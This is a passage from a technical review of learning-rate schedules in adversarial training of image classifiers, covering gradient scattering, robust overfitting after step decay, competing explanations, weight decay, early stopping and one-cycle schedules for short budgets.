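Deep networks don't allow such a simple calculation, but Liu and colleagues derived a limit on how much the gradient of the adversarial loss L_ε can change between two settings of the weights:

$$\|\nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_2)\|\ \le\ A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\epsilon B$$

A is the most the gradient can change per unit of movement in the weights when the input is fixed. B is the most it can change per unit of movement in the input when the weights are fixed. The second term comes from the attack, because the worst inputs for θ₁ and θ₂ both lie within ε of the original image and can therefore be up to 2ε apart. In standard training this term is zero, so nearby weights have nearly the same gradient. In adversarial training it does not shrink as θ₁ and θ₂ get closer, so the gradient can jump between nearby weights. Liu and colleagues call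 these jumps gradient scattering. In the one-weight example, B is 0.5 at θ = 0, so the limit allows a jump of 2ε × 0.5 = ε, which matches the jump in the table.

An update follows a single gradient for the whole length of the step, so it works only if that gradient stays roughly right along the way. An inequality in the proof by Liu and colleagues implies that, leaving aside the noise from sampling batches, an update is certain to lower the adversarial loss if

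$$\eta\ <\ \frac{2}{A}\left(1-\frac{2\epsilon B}{\|\nabla L_\epsilon(\theta)\|}\right)$$

The largest safe learning rate is 2/A in standard training. In adversarial training, it shrinks as ε grows and as the gradient gets smaller. It halves if 2εB is half the length of the gradient, and if the gradient is shorter than 2εB, no learning rate is certain to work. The limit is tight at the start of training, when Liu and colleagues measured smaller gradients for larger ε. The condition is cautious, so a higher rate may still work.

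Late in a long run at a constant learning rate, the gradient goes to zero in standard training, but for adversarial training the paper proves only that gradients much larger than 2εB become rare. For any c above 2, the share of updates with a gradient longer than cεB is at most 4/(c − 2)², so at most a quarter of them exceed 6εB. (The paper prints the bound as 4/(c² − 2c + 4), but the last step of its proof gives the weaker bound used here.) All these results are upper limits, so they are consistent with abrupt changes in the gradient but don't prove that real networks have them.

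### Measurements on real networks

To look for such changes, Liu and colleagues took trained ResNet-18 networks, shifted the weights a short distance both ways along a chosen direction, and compared the perturbations that PGD found at the two points. The perturbations were almost the same when the direction was random. They differed sharply along the direction in which the loss curves most, and robust error rose. So the worst inputs can change abruptly in a real network, but only when the weights move in some directions.

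Two other measurements are harder to interpret. The 20 largest curvatures of the loss around the final weights increased with ε, and so did the length of the gradient over the last 2,000 updates, which was almost zero in standard training. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the adversarially trained weights are still bouncing around at the end. But with cross-entropy loss, an image adds almost no gradient or curvature once the network is nearly certain of the right class. Standard training gets most images to that point, while adversarial training at 8/255 may leave many short of it. Both measurements could therefore reflect how well the network fits its training images, whether or not the weights are bouncing around.

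The direct evidence on learning rates comes from experiments on handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues trained small networks for 100 epochs at various constant rates with Adam, an optimizer that scales the step separately for each weight. When ε was at its full value from the start, training was slow at low rates and could diverge at high ones. Raising ε gradually widened the range of rates that worked. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten epochs helped less, and some runs at the two higher rates they tried still failed to converge. They did not publish a similar sweep for CIFAR-10, so their results don't show how far the attack lowers the usable rate there.

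In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) moved the weights of an untrained network slightly in a random direction. The gradient of the PGD training loss changed abruptly, while the gradients of the clean loss and of TRADES changed smoothly. Gradients for the same images also agreed less from one epoch to the next under PGD training. However, Dong and colleagues note that TRADES and PGD training perform similarly on ordinary data, which suggests that these abrupt changes are not the main cause of slow progress. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, TRADES could fit them but PGD training could not.

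Scattering clearly exists, but how much of the slowdown it causes is still conjecture, because no experiment here varies the amount of scattering while holding ε and the data fixed.

### Curvature at large learning rates

The largest curvature of the loss, called its sharpness, also limits the learning rate. If the loss is ½λθ², its curvature is λ, and gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ at each update, so θ grows instead of shrinking once λ exceeds 2/η. In standard training of deep networks, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability. Training with a learning rate small enough to keep sharpness below 2/η takes more updates. In one example from *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), it took 3,700 updates, compared with 1,000 at a larger rate.

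Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, tracked sharpness during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of network. They used a squared-error loss, a constant learning rate η and gradients over the full training set, so there was no sampling noise. Sharpness rose at first, as in standard training, but then oscillated with a downward trend and fell well below 2/η. This complicates the idea that adversarial training is slow because its loss surface is more sharply curved. Liu and colleagues found higher curvature with a larger ε, but they used a decaying learning rate and cross-entropy loss, which flattens out as the network's predictions become more confident. Feng and Paudice also held the perturbed images fixed when calculating sharpness, so their measure misses the jumps that occur when the perturbations change.

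They also replaced the attack with small random perturbations, redrawn at every update, and sharpness then behaved as it does in standard training. The adversarial pattern apparently requires perturbations that depend on the weights, since changing the inputs at every update is not enough to produce it.

Adversarial training removes a proven advantage of large learning rates in logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. In standard training, a learning rate that grows in proportion to the number of updates T can bring the loss down to about 1/T², while a small fixed rate guarantees only about 1/T. Feng and Paudice proved that in adversarial training, for any sufficiently large T, there is a dataset on which the loss after T updates is still above a fixed constant, whatever the learning rate.

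Their dataset consists of a single example with one large feature and 16T⁴ tiny ones, each smaller than the permitted perturbation. The weights on the tiny features should go to zero, but they keep overshooting it and changing sign. At high learning rates, this raises the loss more than progress on the large feature lowers it. For T = 100, the example would need 1.6 billion features, so image datasets won't necessarily behave this badly. On any fixed dataset that a linear classifier can separate under attack, the loss does fall, roughly as 1/t after t updates.

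### Adversarial least squares

A linear regression model shows more simply why adversarial training may not settle at a constant learning rate. The model predicts a number y from features x as w·x, and its residual is r = w·x − y. Suppose the attacker can add any vector of length at most δ to x. (Here δ is the maximum length and not the perturbation itself.) The attack can shift the residual by up to δ‖w‖ in either direction. The worst perturbation pushes it further from zero, so the worst-case loss is

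$$\tfrac12\big(|r|+\delta\|w\|\big)^2$$

and its gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\big(|r|+\delta\|w\|\big)\left(\mathrm{sign}(r)\,x+\delta\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right)$$

Setting δ = 0 gives the standard gradient, r·x, which is zero when the residual r is zero, but the adversarial gradient need not be. For example, if w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and x = (2, −1), y = 2 and δ = 0.1, the prediction is exactly right but the worst-case loss is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. The gradient is about (1.03, −0.46) if the residual is slightly above zero and about (−0.97, 0.54) if it is slightly below. A tiny change in the weights can therefore nearly reverse the next update.

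If the targets contain no noise, standard least squares has weights at which every residual is zero. Every example's gradient is also zero there, so the updates stop even if the learning rate isn't lowered. At the best weights for the adversarial problem, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients for individual examples usually aren't. An update based on a single example therefore usually still moves the weights, by a distance proportional to the learning rate.

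Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derived the exact course of training for this model when the number of features is very large, the data are Gaussian and each update uses one new example. In noiseless standard least squares, any constant learning rate below a fixed threshold brings the weights steadily closer to the minimizer. With an attack, the threshold depends on the current weights and falls to zero at the minimizer. Any constant rate therefore exceeds the threshold once the weights get close enough, so none guarantees that the weights keep moving closer to the minimizer. In Sabelli's formula, ordinary noise in the targets has the same effect, even without an attack (δ = 0).

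The attack also changes the effective learning rate. Sabelli shows that training behaves much like ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on ‖w‖², except that the penalty and the learning rate vary during the run. If s is the root-mean-square residual, the effective rate is

$$\eta\left(1+\delta\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\|w\|}{s}\right)$$

With δ = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 5, this is 1.08η when s is 5 and 1.80η when s has fallen to 0.5. A constant learning rate therefore acts like an increasing one as the fit improves, when the weights need smaller steps.

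### Two idealized schedules

Sabelli compares two ways to choose the learning rate at each update. The Polyak step size, which is half the threshold for descent, brings the weights as close to the adversarial minimizer as one update can. Exact line search picks the rate that lowers the adversarial loss most in one update. Both require information that is unavailable during training, such as the location of the minimizer or the distribution of the data, but they show what a good schedule would depend on.

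The two schedules differ mainly when some features vary much more than others. Errors in the weights of low-variance features barely affect the loss, so line search, which considers only the loss after the next update, tends not to take the large steps that would correct them. Suppose half the features have a variance of 1.9 and half have 0.1, and all the remaining excess loss comes from the second half. This imbalance alone makes the line-search rate about 6% of the Polyak rate if the effective ridge penalty is near zero, and 39% if the penalty is 1. A strong attack raises the penalty, which brings the two schedules closer together.

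They can also differ because the penalty changes during training. Line search responds to the penalty's current value, whereas the Polyak step size also depends on the penalty's value at the minimizer. In simulations with features of similar variance, the two schedules performed about equally well.

Copying either schedule for a deep network would be risky. A ResNet-18 trains repeatedly on the same 50,000 images, its internal features change during training, and the attack used in training only approximates the worst case. The schedule that minimizes the training loss fastest may also miss the weights with the best robust test accuracy. The argument for lowering the learning rate is more likely to apply to deep networks, since it requires only that individual gradients stay away from zero near the end of training.

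A linear model's output has to change around every example unless all its weights are zero. A deep network, however, could keep its output constant around each training image and change it only between images, in which case the worst-case loss and its gradient could both approach zero.

### Why robust fitting needs larger networks

A function that stays constant around each of 50,000 images has to be more complicated than one that is only correct at 50,000 points. Liu and colleagues summarize earlier experiments consistent with this. Adversarial training can fail in small networks where standard training still works, and as networks grow, robust accuracy keeps rising after the clean accuracy of standard training has leveled off.

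In *Phase-shifted Adversarial Training* (2023), WRN-34-10 scored 1.4 points higher than a smaller network in clean accuracy after standard training (94.5% against 93.1%) and 6 points higher in robust accuracy after PGD training (56.8% against 50.8%, under a 50-step attack). However, clean accuracy had less room to rise, and Pang and colleagues found that WRN-34-10 was only three points higher than ResNet-18 in robust accuracy. On ImageNet, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that a deeper model gained more robustness from adversarial training than a smaller one and lost less clean accuracy.

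Theoretical results are mixed on how much larger the networks have to be. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) proves that fitting N examples robustly takes about √N parameters, the same order as fitting them without robustness, if the permitted perturbation is tiny compared with the distance between classes. For a dataset with the dimensions of CIFAR-10, "tiny" means less than one ten-millionth of that distance. For larger perturbations, the number of parameters it proves sufficient grows with the size of the perturbation. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) shows that layer width needs to grow only with the logarithm of N. These theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them.

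Even when a network is large enough to fit the adversarial examples, training can fail to find weights that do so. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* attributes the training error that remained after 100 epochs to insufficient capacity, but notes that longer training could also remove it. Dong and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 to almost 100% training accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255. With random labels, PGD training failed on this network with every optimizer, budget and number of attack steps they tried. TRADES still reached nearly 100%, so the network was large enough to fit the random labels. PGD training also succeeded when they began with the clean loss and gradually shifted the weight to the adversarial loss.

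Liu and colleagues saw the same thing in very small networks for handwritten digits. The two narrowest networks failed to converge with a constant ε but did well when ε rose gradually. One likely cause is that a whole layer can go dead, outputting zero for every image. The network's output then no longer depends on the input, which makes it immune to perturbations but useless, and no gradient reaches the earlier layers to repair it. Narrow layers go dead more easily, so extra width may help partly by making training more reliable, though it also increases the compute needed for every pass.

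## Step decay and the loss of robustness in long runs

At a constant learning rate, adversarially trained weights may never settle, so a schedule has to lower the rate at some point. But continuing to train after the rate drops can make the network less robust on new images. Rice and colleagues showed this by training a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with PGD-10, starting at a rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error (100% minus robust accuracy) fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of the run, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Clean test error fell slightly.

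They saw the same robust overfitting on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers:

| Dataset | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Clean error at lowest robust error | Final clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |

The CIFAR-100 network was robust on 28.1% of test images at its best and 21.4% at the end, so it lost almost a quarter of its robustness. Networks trained with FGSM and TRADES also got worse late in training, by about six points each on CIFAR-10. Larger networks have the same problem. Doubling the width of the WRN-28-10 lowered the best robust error to 41.8%, but the error still rose seven points by the end of training, to 48.8%.

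In Li and colleagues' experiments, a 200-epoch standard training run ended slightly more accurate than a 100-epoch one. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared standard and adversarial training directly. After the learning rate was cut at epoch 100, clean test accuracy fell only slightly in standard training, while robust test accuracy dropped rapidly in adversarial training.

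With PGD-10, the last 90 epochs of a 200-epoch run take about 387,000 passes, roughly as many as five full 200-epoch runs of standard training, and they leave the network less robust than it was before those epochs.

### Five schedules compared

Robustness started to fall right after a sudden cut in the learning rate, so a gentler decay might have avoided the loss. Rice and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18. Their 200-epoch runs used step decay, one-cycle, cosine or their version of linear decay, which levels off at 0.01. A 500-epoch run used multiple-step decay, which starts at 0.1 and lowers the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs.

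Robust overfitting appeared under all five schedules. The smoother schedules only made the error curve smoother, and none of their best checkpoints was as robust as the best one from step decay. One-cycle reached its best checkpoint near the end of the run, later than most of the others. Extending one-cycle from 200 to 300 epochs made both its best and final checkpoints worse.

A likely reason is the time each schedule spends at intermediate learning rates. Step decay drops from 0.1 to 0.01 from one update to the next, while the cosine schedule takes 59 epochs to go from 0.05 to 0.01. The network can start to overfit during those epochs, before the weights have fully settled.

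The comparison is less informative about compute because Rice and colleagues gave each schedule a fixed length and looked for the best checkpoint in each run. Step decay reaches its best checkpoint soon after epoch 100, but they did not train a cosine run compressed to 110 epochs, so their results don't show which schedule is best for that budget. Schedule length clearly matters, since a 50-epoch one-cycle run with FGSM ended about as robust as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch step-decay run.

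### Tuning the cut

Rice and colleagues then varied the step-decay schedule for ResNet-18, one setting at a time. The baseline cuts the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 and reaches a robust error of 46.7% at its best checkpoint. They left out the last 50 epochs of the usual run because most of the overfitting happens soon after the first cut.

| Setting | Values tried | Best robust error |
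|---|---|---|
| Epoch of the cut | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 47.4%, 47.3%, 46.9%, 47.3% |
| Rate before the cut | 0.06, 0.08, 0.3, 0.5 | 47.4%, 46.7%, 48.7%, 51.0% |
| Rate after the cut | 0.006, 0.008, 0.03, 0.05 | 46.0%, 46.1%, 47.8%, 49.3% |

Cutting the learning rate at epoch 60 instead of epoch 100 raises the error by 0.7 points. If training stops ten epochs after the cut, the earlier cut also shortens the run from 110 epochs to 70, which saves 36% of the compute, or about 172,000 passes with PGD-10. The 70-epoch run uses 65% less compute than a full 200-epoch run. Ten epochs should be enough to include the best checkpoint, which came at epoch 108 in a similar run in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025).

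Even the loss of 0.7 points may be partly noise. With 10,000 test images and an error near 47%, the standard error of a single measurement is about half a point. Testing two networks on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but two training runs with identical settings would also differ, and Rice and colleagues report no repeated runs for this table. The results for the timing of the cut also don't follow a steady trend, since cutting at epoch 90 was worse than at epoch 80. The large effects are more trustworthy. A starting rate of 0.5 raises the error by more than four points, and cutting the rate only to 0.05 raises it by 2.6.

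### Why the cut helps at first

Cutting the learning rate lets the fluctuating weights settle, which helps on both training and test images. The last row of the tuning table fits this explanation, because the best checkpoint improves steadily as the rate after the cut falls from 0.05 to 0.006.

But a deeper cut also leads to more overfitting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, divided the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 (no cut) to 20. Robust test accuracy stayed about level to the end of training without a cut, but began to fall soon after any cut, and larger factors led to larger losses. Researchers have offered several explanations for why continued training at a low rate reduces robustness.

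### Training as a game between network and attacker

Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game between the attack, which raises the loss by changing the images, and the optimizer, which lowers it by changing the weights. Their explanation depends on non-robust features, patterns that correlate with a class in the data but that a small perturbation can add or remove.

An attack might add faint deer-like patterns to a training image of a frog, causing the network to classify it as a deer. At a high learning rate, the optimizer can't fit many such images, and the attack and the network stay in balance. At a low rate, it can fit a more intricate decision boundary that classifies the image as a frog, but the network then partly learns, wrongly, that deer-like patterns indicate a frog. An attacker can then make the network mistake a test image of a deer for a frog by adding deer-like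 patterns, which are easy to find starting from a picture of a deer.

Wang and colleagues tested several parts of this explanation:

- They saved perturbed training images that the network got wrong at epoch 60 and tried them again after epoch 150. Without a cut in the rate, the later network classified fewer than 25% of them correctly. With a cut, it classified most of them correctly, but this improvement did not carry over to test images.
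- They added non-robust features to the training images before adversarial training. Stronger features led to a larger loss of robustness after the cut, and to a much smaller loss when there was no cut.
- They compared pairs of classes. If the network had often mistaken perturbed training frogs for deer before the cut, it was more likely to start mistaking perturbed test deer for frogs after it. This correlation was almost absent without a cut.

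The prediction about pairs of classes is the most distinctive, but the result has another possible explanation. Networks confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, in both directions, so the same correlation could appear if overfitting of any kind mainly added errors between similar classes. The experiment with added features is stronger evidence because Wang and colleagues changed the supposed cause and saw the effect change.

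However, robust overfitting can begin without a cut in the learning rate. On SVHN, where Rice and colleagues started at a rate of 0.01, robust error began to rise before the first cut. They suggest that the rate was already low enough for overfitting to begin. This still fits the game explanation if overfitting depends on the rate being low rather than on the act of lowering it.

### Memorizing the hard images

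The loss of robustness may also come from the hard training images that the network learns late. Lee and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training. After the learning-rate cut at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to rise, while robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images stayed the same. The network therefore mostly fit hard images during the low-rate epochs, and what it learned from them did not help on the test set.

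An attack makes hard images harder but changes easy ones little. Lee and colleagues proved a version of this for a two-class linear classifier, where the size of an update depends on the probability the model gives the wrong class. If an attack moves an image from a distance of 1 to 0.5 from the decision boundary, that probability rises from 27% to 38%. Moving an image from 4 to 3.5 raises it only from 1.8% to 2.9%.

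Dong and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to the labels. An image close to the boundary between two classes can look ambiguous once an attack has perturbed it, but the usual label still assigns full probability to a single class. The network has to memorize the image to fit that label.

Removing images from the training set directly tests whether hard images cause robust overfitting. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. With PGD training, robust overfitting occurred on a random subset, was most severe on the hardest images, and did not occur on the easiest. Standard training did not overfit severely on any of these subsets. Lee and colleagues trained on all the images for 100 epochs, then either dropped the hard ones or continued with the full set. Dropping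 them raised robust test accuracy, and in standard training it raised clean accuracy by a smaller amount.

Hard images are useful earlier in training. Ramesh and colleagues selected images before training began, and robust accuracy was still rising as they added harder ones. The two results are compatible if the network learns something general from hard images when the learning rate is high and memorizes them when it is low.

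*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* argues nearly the opposite. It proposes that as training goes on, a growing number of images lie far from the decision boundary, and that these easy images overwhelm the network and cause robust overfitting. Its method therefore gives more weight to images that the network already misclassifies or that an attack can cause it to misclassify in a few steps. The paper reports that this reduces overfitting, although it should make overfitting worse if memorizing hard images were the whole problem. But training on the easiest 10,000 images didn't produce overfitting, as it should have if easy images were the cause. Reweighting also changes how strongly the network fits every other image, so its success doesn't show that the paper's explanation is right.

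A theorem in *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the memorization account some support. It applies to regression with squared-error loss and noisy labels. If the model's training error is below the noise level and its output changes slowly enough with the input, its robust error on new data must exceed its robust error on the training data. Robust overfitting also requires test error to get worse over time, which the theorem doesn't address.

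### Forgetting features that classes share

Wei and colleagues propose that, late in training, the network relies less on features that several classes share. Cars and trucks both have wheels, for example, so wheels help to distinguish a car from a frog but also raise the network's score for "truck". Early in training the loss is high, and using wheels lowers it. Later, the remaining loss comes partly from the score for "truck", and the network can reduce it by relying on features that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. When an attack disturbs those features, the network then has fewer others with which to identify the car.

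To measure this, they calculated how much each feature in the network's last layer contributes to the score for the correct class, averaged over perturbed test images of that class. They compared the resulting lists for every pair of classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two classes use the features in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common. Adding up the positive values gives a single score for the network:

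| Training ε | Score at epoch 10 | Score at best checkpoint | Final score | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

With ten classes, the score adds up similarities over 90 ordered pairs, so a score of 25.6 is an average similarity of about 0.28, and 9.0 is an average of 0.10. The score also fell between the best and final checkpoints on CIFAR-100 and in a vision transformer. It changed little when ε was 2/255, where there is hardly any robust overfitting, or in the late stages of standard training.

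These measurements show that sharing and robustness decline together, but not which causes which. The sharing score also doesn't reliably predict robustness. At 8/255, the network shared more features at epoch 10 than at the end of training, but its robust accuracy was lower (36.9% versus 42.5%).

Wei and colleagues also analyzed a simple linear model with three classes. They proved that when ε exceeds some threshold, minimizing the robust loss sets the weight on shared features to zero, even though a positive weight would classify more perturbed inputs correctly. The proof uses the average loss over all possible data, so this conflict between loss and accuracy would exist even with unlimited training images. Real robust overfitting differs in that the robust loss on test images rises as well.

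### Where the explanations conflict

The game explanation and the memorization explanation are easy to combine. The hard images are largely the ones on which the attack still succeeds before the learning-rate cut, and the lower rate allows the network to fit them. Both explanations attribute the loss of robustness to false patterns that the network learns, while the forgetting explanation attributes it to useful features that the network loses.

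*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) provides evidence that networks lose robustness by learning something harmful late in training. It examines test images that lose their robustness between the most robust checkpoint and the last one. The final network still classifies clean versions of these images correctly, but much smaller perturbations fool it. The paper concludes that overfitting shrinks the safety margin around the images without erasing the features that identify them, and that the likely cause is memorized noise in the training images. These results don't rule out forgetting, because a network could stop using wheels to identify cars and still recognize a clean one by its roof.

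All sides also have to explain why robust overfitting seems to ease at very large ε. Wang and colleagues found that it was worst at around 10/255 and milder beyond that. They reason that a strong enough attack produces images that the network can't fit even at a low learning rate. Wei and colleagues reason that the network learns fewer shared features and so has fewer to forget. The easing may be smaller than it looks. In the table above, robust accuracy falls by 5.3 points at 8/255 and by only 3.2 points at 16/255, but the networks trained with a larger ε also had less robustness to lose. As a share of the best robust accuracy, the drop is 11% at 8/255, 12% at 12/255 and 10% at 16/255.

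Memorization has the best support, because several groups changed the training data or the learning rate and saw overfitting change as predicted. The evidence for forgetting consists mainly of measurements on finished networks. It remains unclear how memorizing a few thousand images makes the network easier to fool on others.

### Weight decay changes when overfitting starts

The best time to cut the rate also depends on weight decay. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 for 110 epochs, with cuts at epochs 100 and 105, and kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy:

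| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

The difference doesn't show up in clean accuracy. With weaker weight decay, the network learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner, well before the learning-rate cut at epoch 100. This is further evidence that overfitting doesn't require a cut.

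Cutting the learning rate earlier can't fully make up for weak weight decay. Pang and colleagues tested this by moving the cuts in runs with weak weight decay to epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting set in. Clean accuracy matched that of the network with a weight decay of 0.0005, but robust accuracy was still lower. The earlier cuts do save compute, since training could stop at around epoch 50.

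Weight decay and the schedule may be linked because these networks normalize the output of each layer. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant therefore leaves its output the same, and an update of a given size matters less when the weights are large. Weak weight decay lets the weights grow, so it acts like a lower learning rate. That would explain why the networks overfit early at a nominal rate of 0.1, although Pang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

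Weight decay seems to matter less in short runs. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 in a 15-epoch FGSM run with a one-cycle schedule, PGD-10 accuracy rose by only one point, compared with 4.5 points in the 110-epoch run. The two runs also trained on different attacks, so length may not be the only reason.

Differences in weight decay can easily distort comparisons between papers. Mądry and colleagues used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. For WRN-34-10, that difference alone changes the result by 4.5 points, several times the effect of moving the learning-rate cut from epoch 100 to epoch 60 on ResNet-18. Increasing weight decay further doesn't solve the overfitting problem. Rice and colleagues tried values up to 5 and lowered the best robust error only slightly, from 46.7% to 46.4%. Values large enough to stop the overfitting made the network worse overall.

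### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep the checkpoint from just after the learning-rate cut. For the WRN-28-10, this lowers robust error by 8.2 points compared with the final network. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping also accounts for much of the progress that earlier papers had credited to new training methods. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4%, while ordinary PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same kind of network under the same attack. TRADES had also benefited from early stopping, since its published code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and ends training one epoch later. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to convergence, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

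They then tried common remedies for overfitting on ResNet-18, where early stopping with a validation set gives a robust error of 46.9%. Training with cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, ended at 48.8%, and training with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, ended at 49.1%. Combining either one with early stopping did little better than early stopping alone, and only adding unlabeled images clearly beat it.

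Later methods do better. Wang and colleagues compared several in 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 with a version of ResNet-18, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| TRADES | 48.1% | 46.4% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 49.8% | 49.4% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.1% | 49.9% |
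| ReBAT | 51.1% | 51.2% |

Distillation trains the network partly on the predictions of another network, the teacher. Dong and colleagues propose temporal ensembling, which trains the network partly on an average of its own earlier predictions. Both methods replace all-or-nothing labels with softer ones. Adversarial weight perturbation shifts the weights in a direction that increases the loss before each update, so that training favors weights that still work well after small changes. Wang and colleagues' method, ReBAT, penalizes differences between the predictions of the current network and those of a weight-averaged copy, and cuts the learning rate by a smaller factor.

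Early stopping alone gains 5.2 points over the final PGD-10 network. ReBAT adds 3.6 more, but it uses all 200 epochs, while PGD-10 training could have stopped at about 110. The table therefore doesn't show which method is best at the smaller budget. As a rough guide, Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 110 epochs and reached 48.5% under AutoAttack, so ReBAT and the extra 90 epochs together add about 2.7 points.

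A small cut worked better for ReBAT than in the tuning table, where lowering the rate only to 0.05 was 2.6 points worse than lowering it to 0.01. The two papers tested different weights. Rice and colleagues tested the current weights, which still fluctuate a lot at a rate of 0.05. Wang and colleagues tested averaged weights, and found that dividing the rate by 2 gave a more robust best checkpoint than dividing it by 10, with only slight overfitting afterward. Averaging had already removed much of the fluctuation that a deep cut would otherwise remove.

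They also tried to restore the balance between the model and the attack by strengthening the attack after the learning-rate cut. Raising the training ε from 8/255 to 12/255 reduced overfitting and brought the averaged weights' accuracy under PGD-20 to more than 57%, but raising it to 16/255 hurt robustness. The stronger attack takes about 15 steps instead of 10, so each epoch after the cut needs about 16 passes per batch instead of 11, or about 45% more compute.

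When overfitting is under control, longer training can help again, but only slightly. Wang and colleagues combined ReBAT with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. Extending the run from 200 to 500 epochs raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 50.2% to 51.3%. ReBAT without CutMix had already reached 51.2% after 200 epochs, so adding CutMix and 300 more epochs improved on the simpler recipe by only 0.1 percentage points.

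Recent work mostly refines these remedies. Lee and colleagues found no practical way to choose the best threshold for dropping hard images, so they keep all the images and soften each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. This improved robustness across several datasets and training methods. Wei and colleagues suggest that soft labels work because a label that gives "truck" a small share of the probability for a car no longer penalizes the network for using features that cars and trucks share, such as wheels. In their distillation run, feature sharing between classes hardly fell from the best checkpoint to the last.

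Early stopping is still necessary with a faster optimizer. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tests Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of each update across directions, on networks that must resist several types of perturbation at once. By epochs 10 to 15, Muon had reached 40–44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 25–35% for stochastic gradient descent. Robust overfitting still occurred late in several Muon runs, and the paper recommends choosing the checkpoint by robust accuracy on validation data.

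## One-cycle and adaptive schedules for short training budgets

The step-decay runs described so far hold the learning rate near 0.1 for at least 60 epochs before the first cut. With PGD-10, 60 epochs take about 258,000 passes, which is more than three full runs of standard training. A smaller budget requires a schedule that covers both high and low rates in a few epochs, and most researchers choose the one-cycle schedule.

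### Setting the peak, the rise and the fall

A range test finds the peak learning rate by raising the rate during a trial run until accuracy starts to drop. Smith (2018), in *A disciplined approach to neural network hyper-parameters*, takes the rate at that point as the highest usable peak. A constant rate must be lower, because training then takes full-sized steps from random weights and may otherwise never begin to converge. For a single cycle, Smith suggests starting at a tenth or a twentieth of the peak and warns that raising the rate too steeply can make training unstable.

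For adversarial training, Wong and colleagues chose a peak learning rate of 0.2 for FGSM and PGD-7, but only 0.04 for free training. In a 10-epoch PGD-7 run, the learning rate rises from zero to 0.2 over the first 1,955 updates, then falls back to zero over the next 1,955, and is still 0.04 at the start of the last epoch.

Smith and Topin ran learning-rate range tests of 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 updates on a 56-layer residual network and got similar results, so a short test is enough. But even 5,000 updates are more than the 3,910 in a 10-epoch run. If the test uses the full attack, it can take more compute than the training run, so on a small budget it makes sense to start from a published learning rate such as 0.2.

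A model with one weight shows why the rate has to fall at the end. Suppose the loss is ½λθ² and each batch adds random noise with variance σ² to the gradient. At a constant learning rate η, the weight keeps fluctuating around the minimum at zero, and the long-run average of θ² is

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{\lambda\,(2-\eta\lambda)}$$

With λ = σ = 1, this is 0.11 at a rate of 0.2 and 0.001 at a rate of 0.002. The low rate leaves far less scatter, but it needs about 1,150 updates to shrink the initial error tenfold, whereas the high rate needs about ten. A short run can use the high rate to get close to the minimum and then lower it to remove most of the scatter. Lowering the rate at the end may matter even more in adversarial training, where the gradients for individual images can stay large throughout the run.

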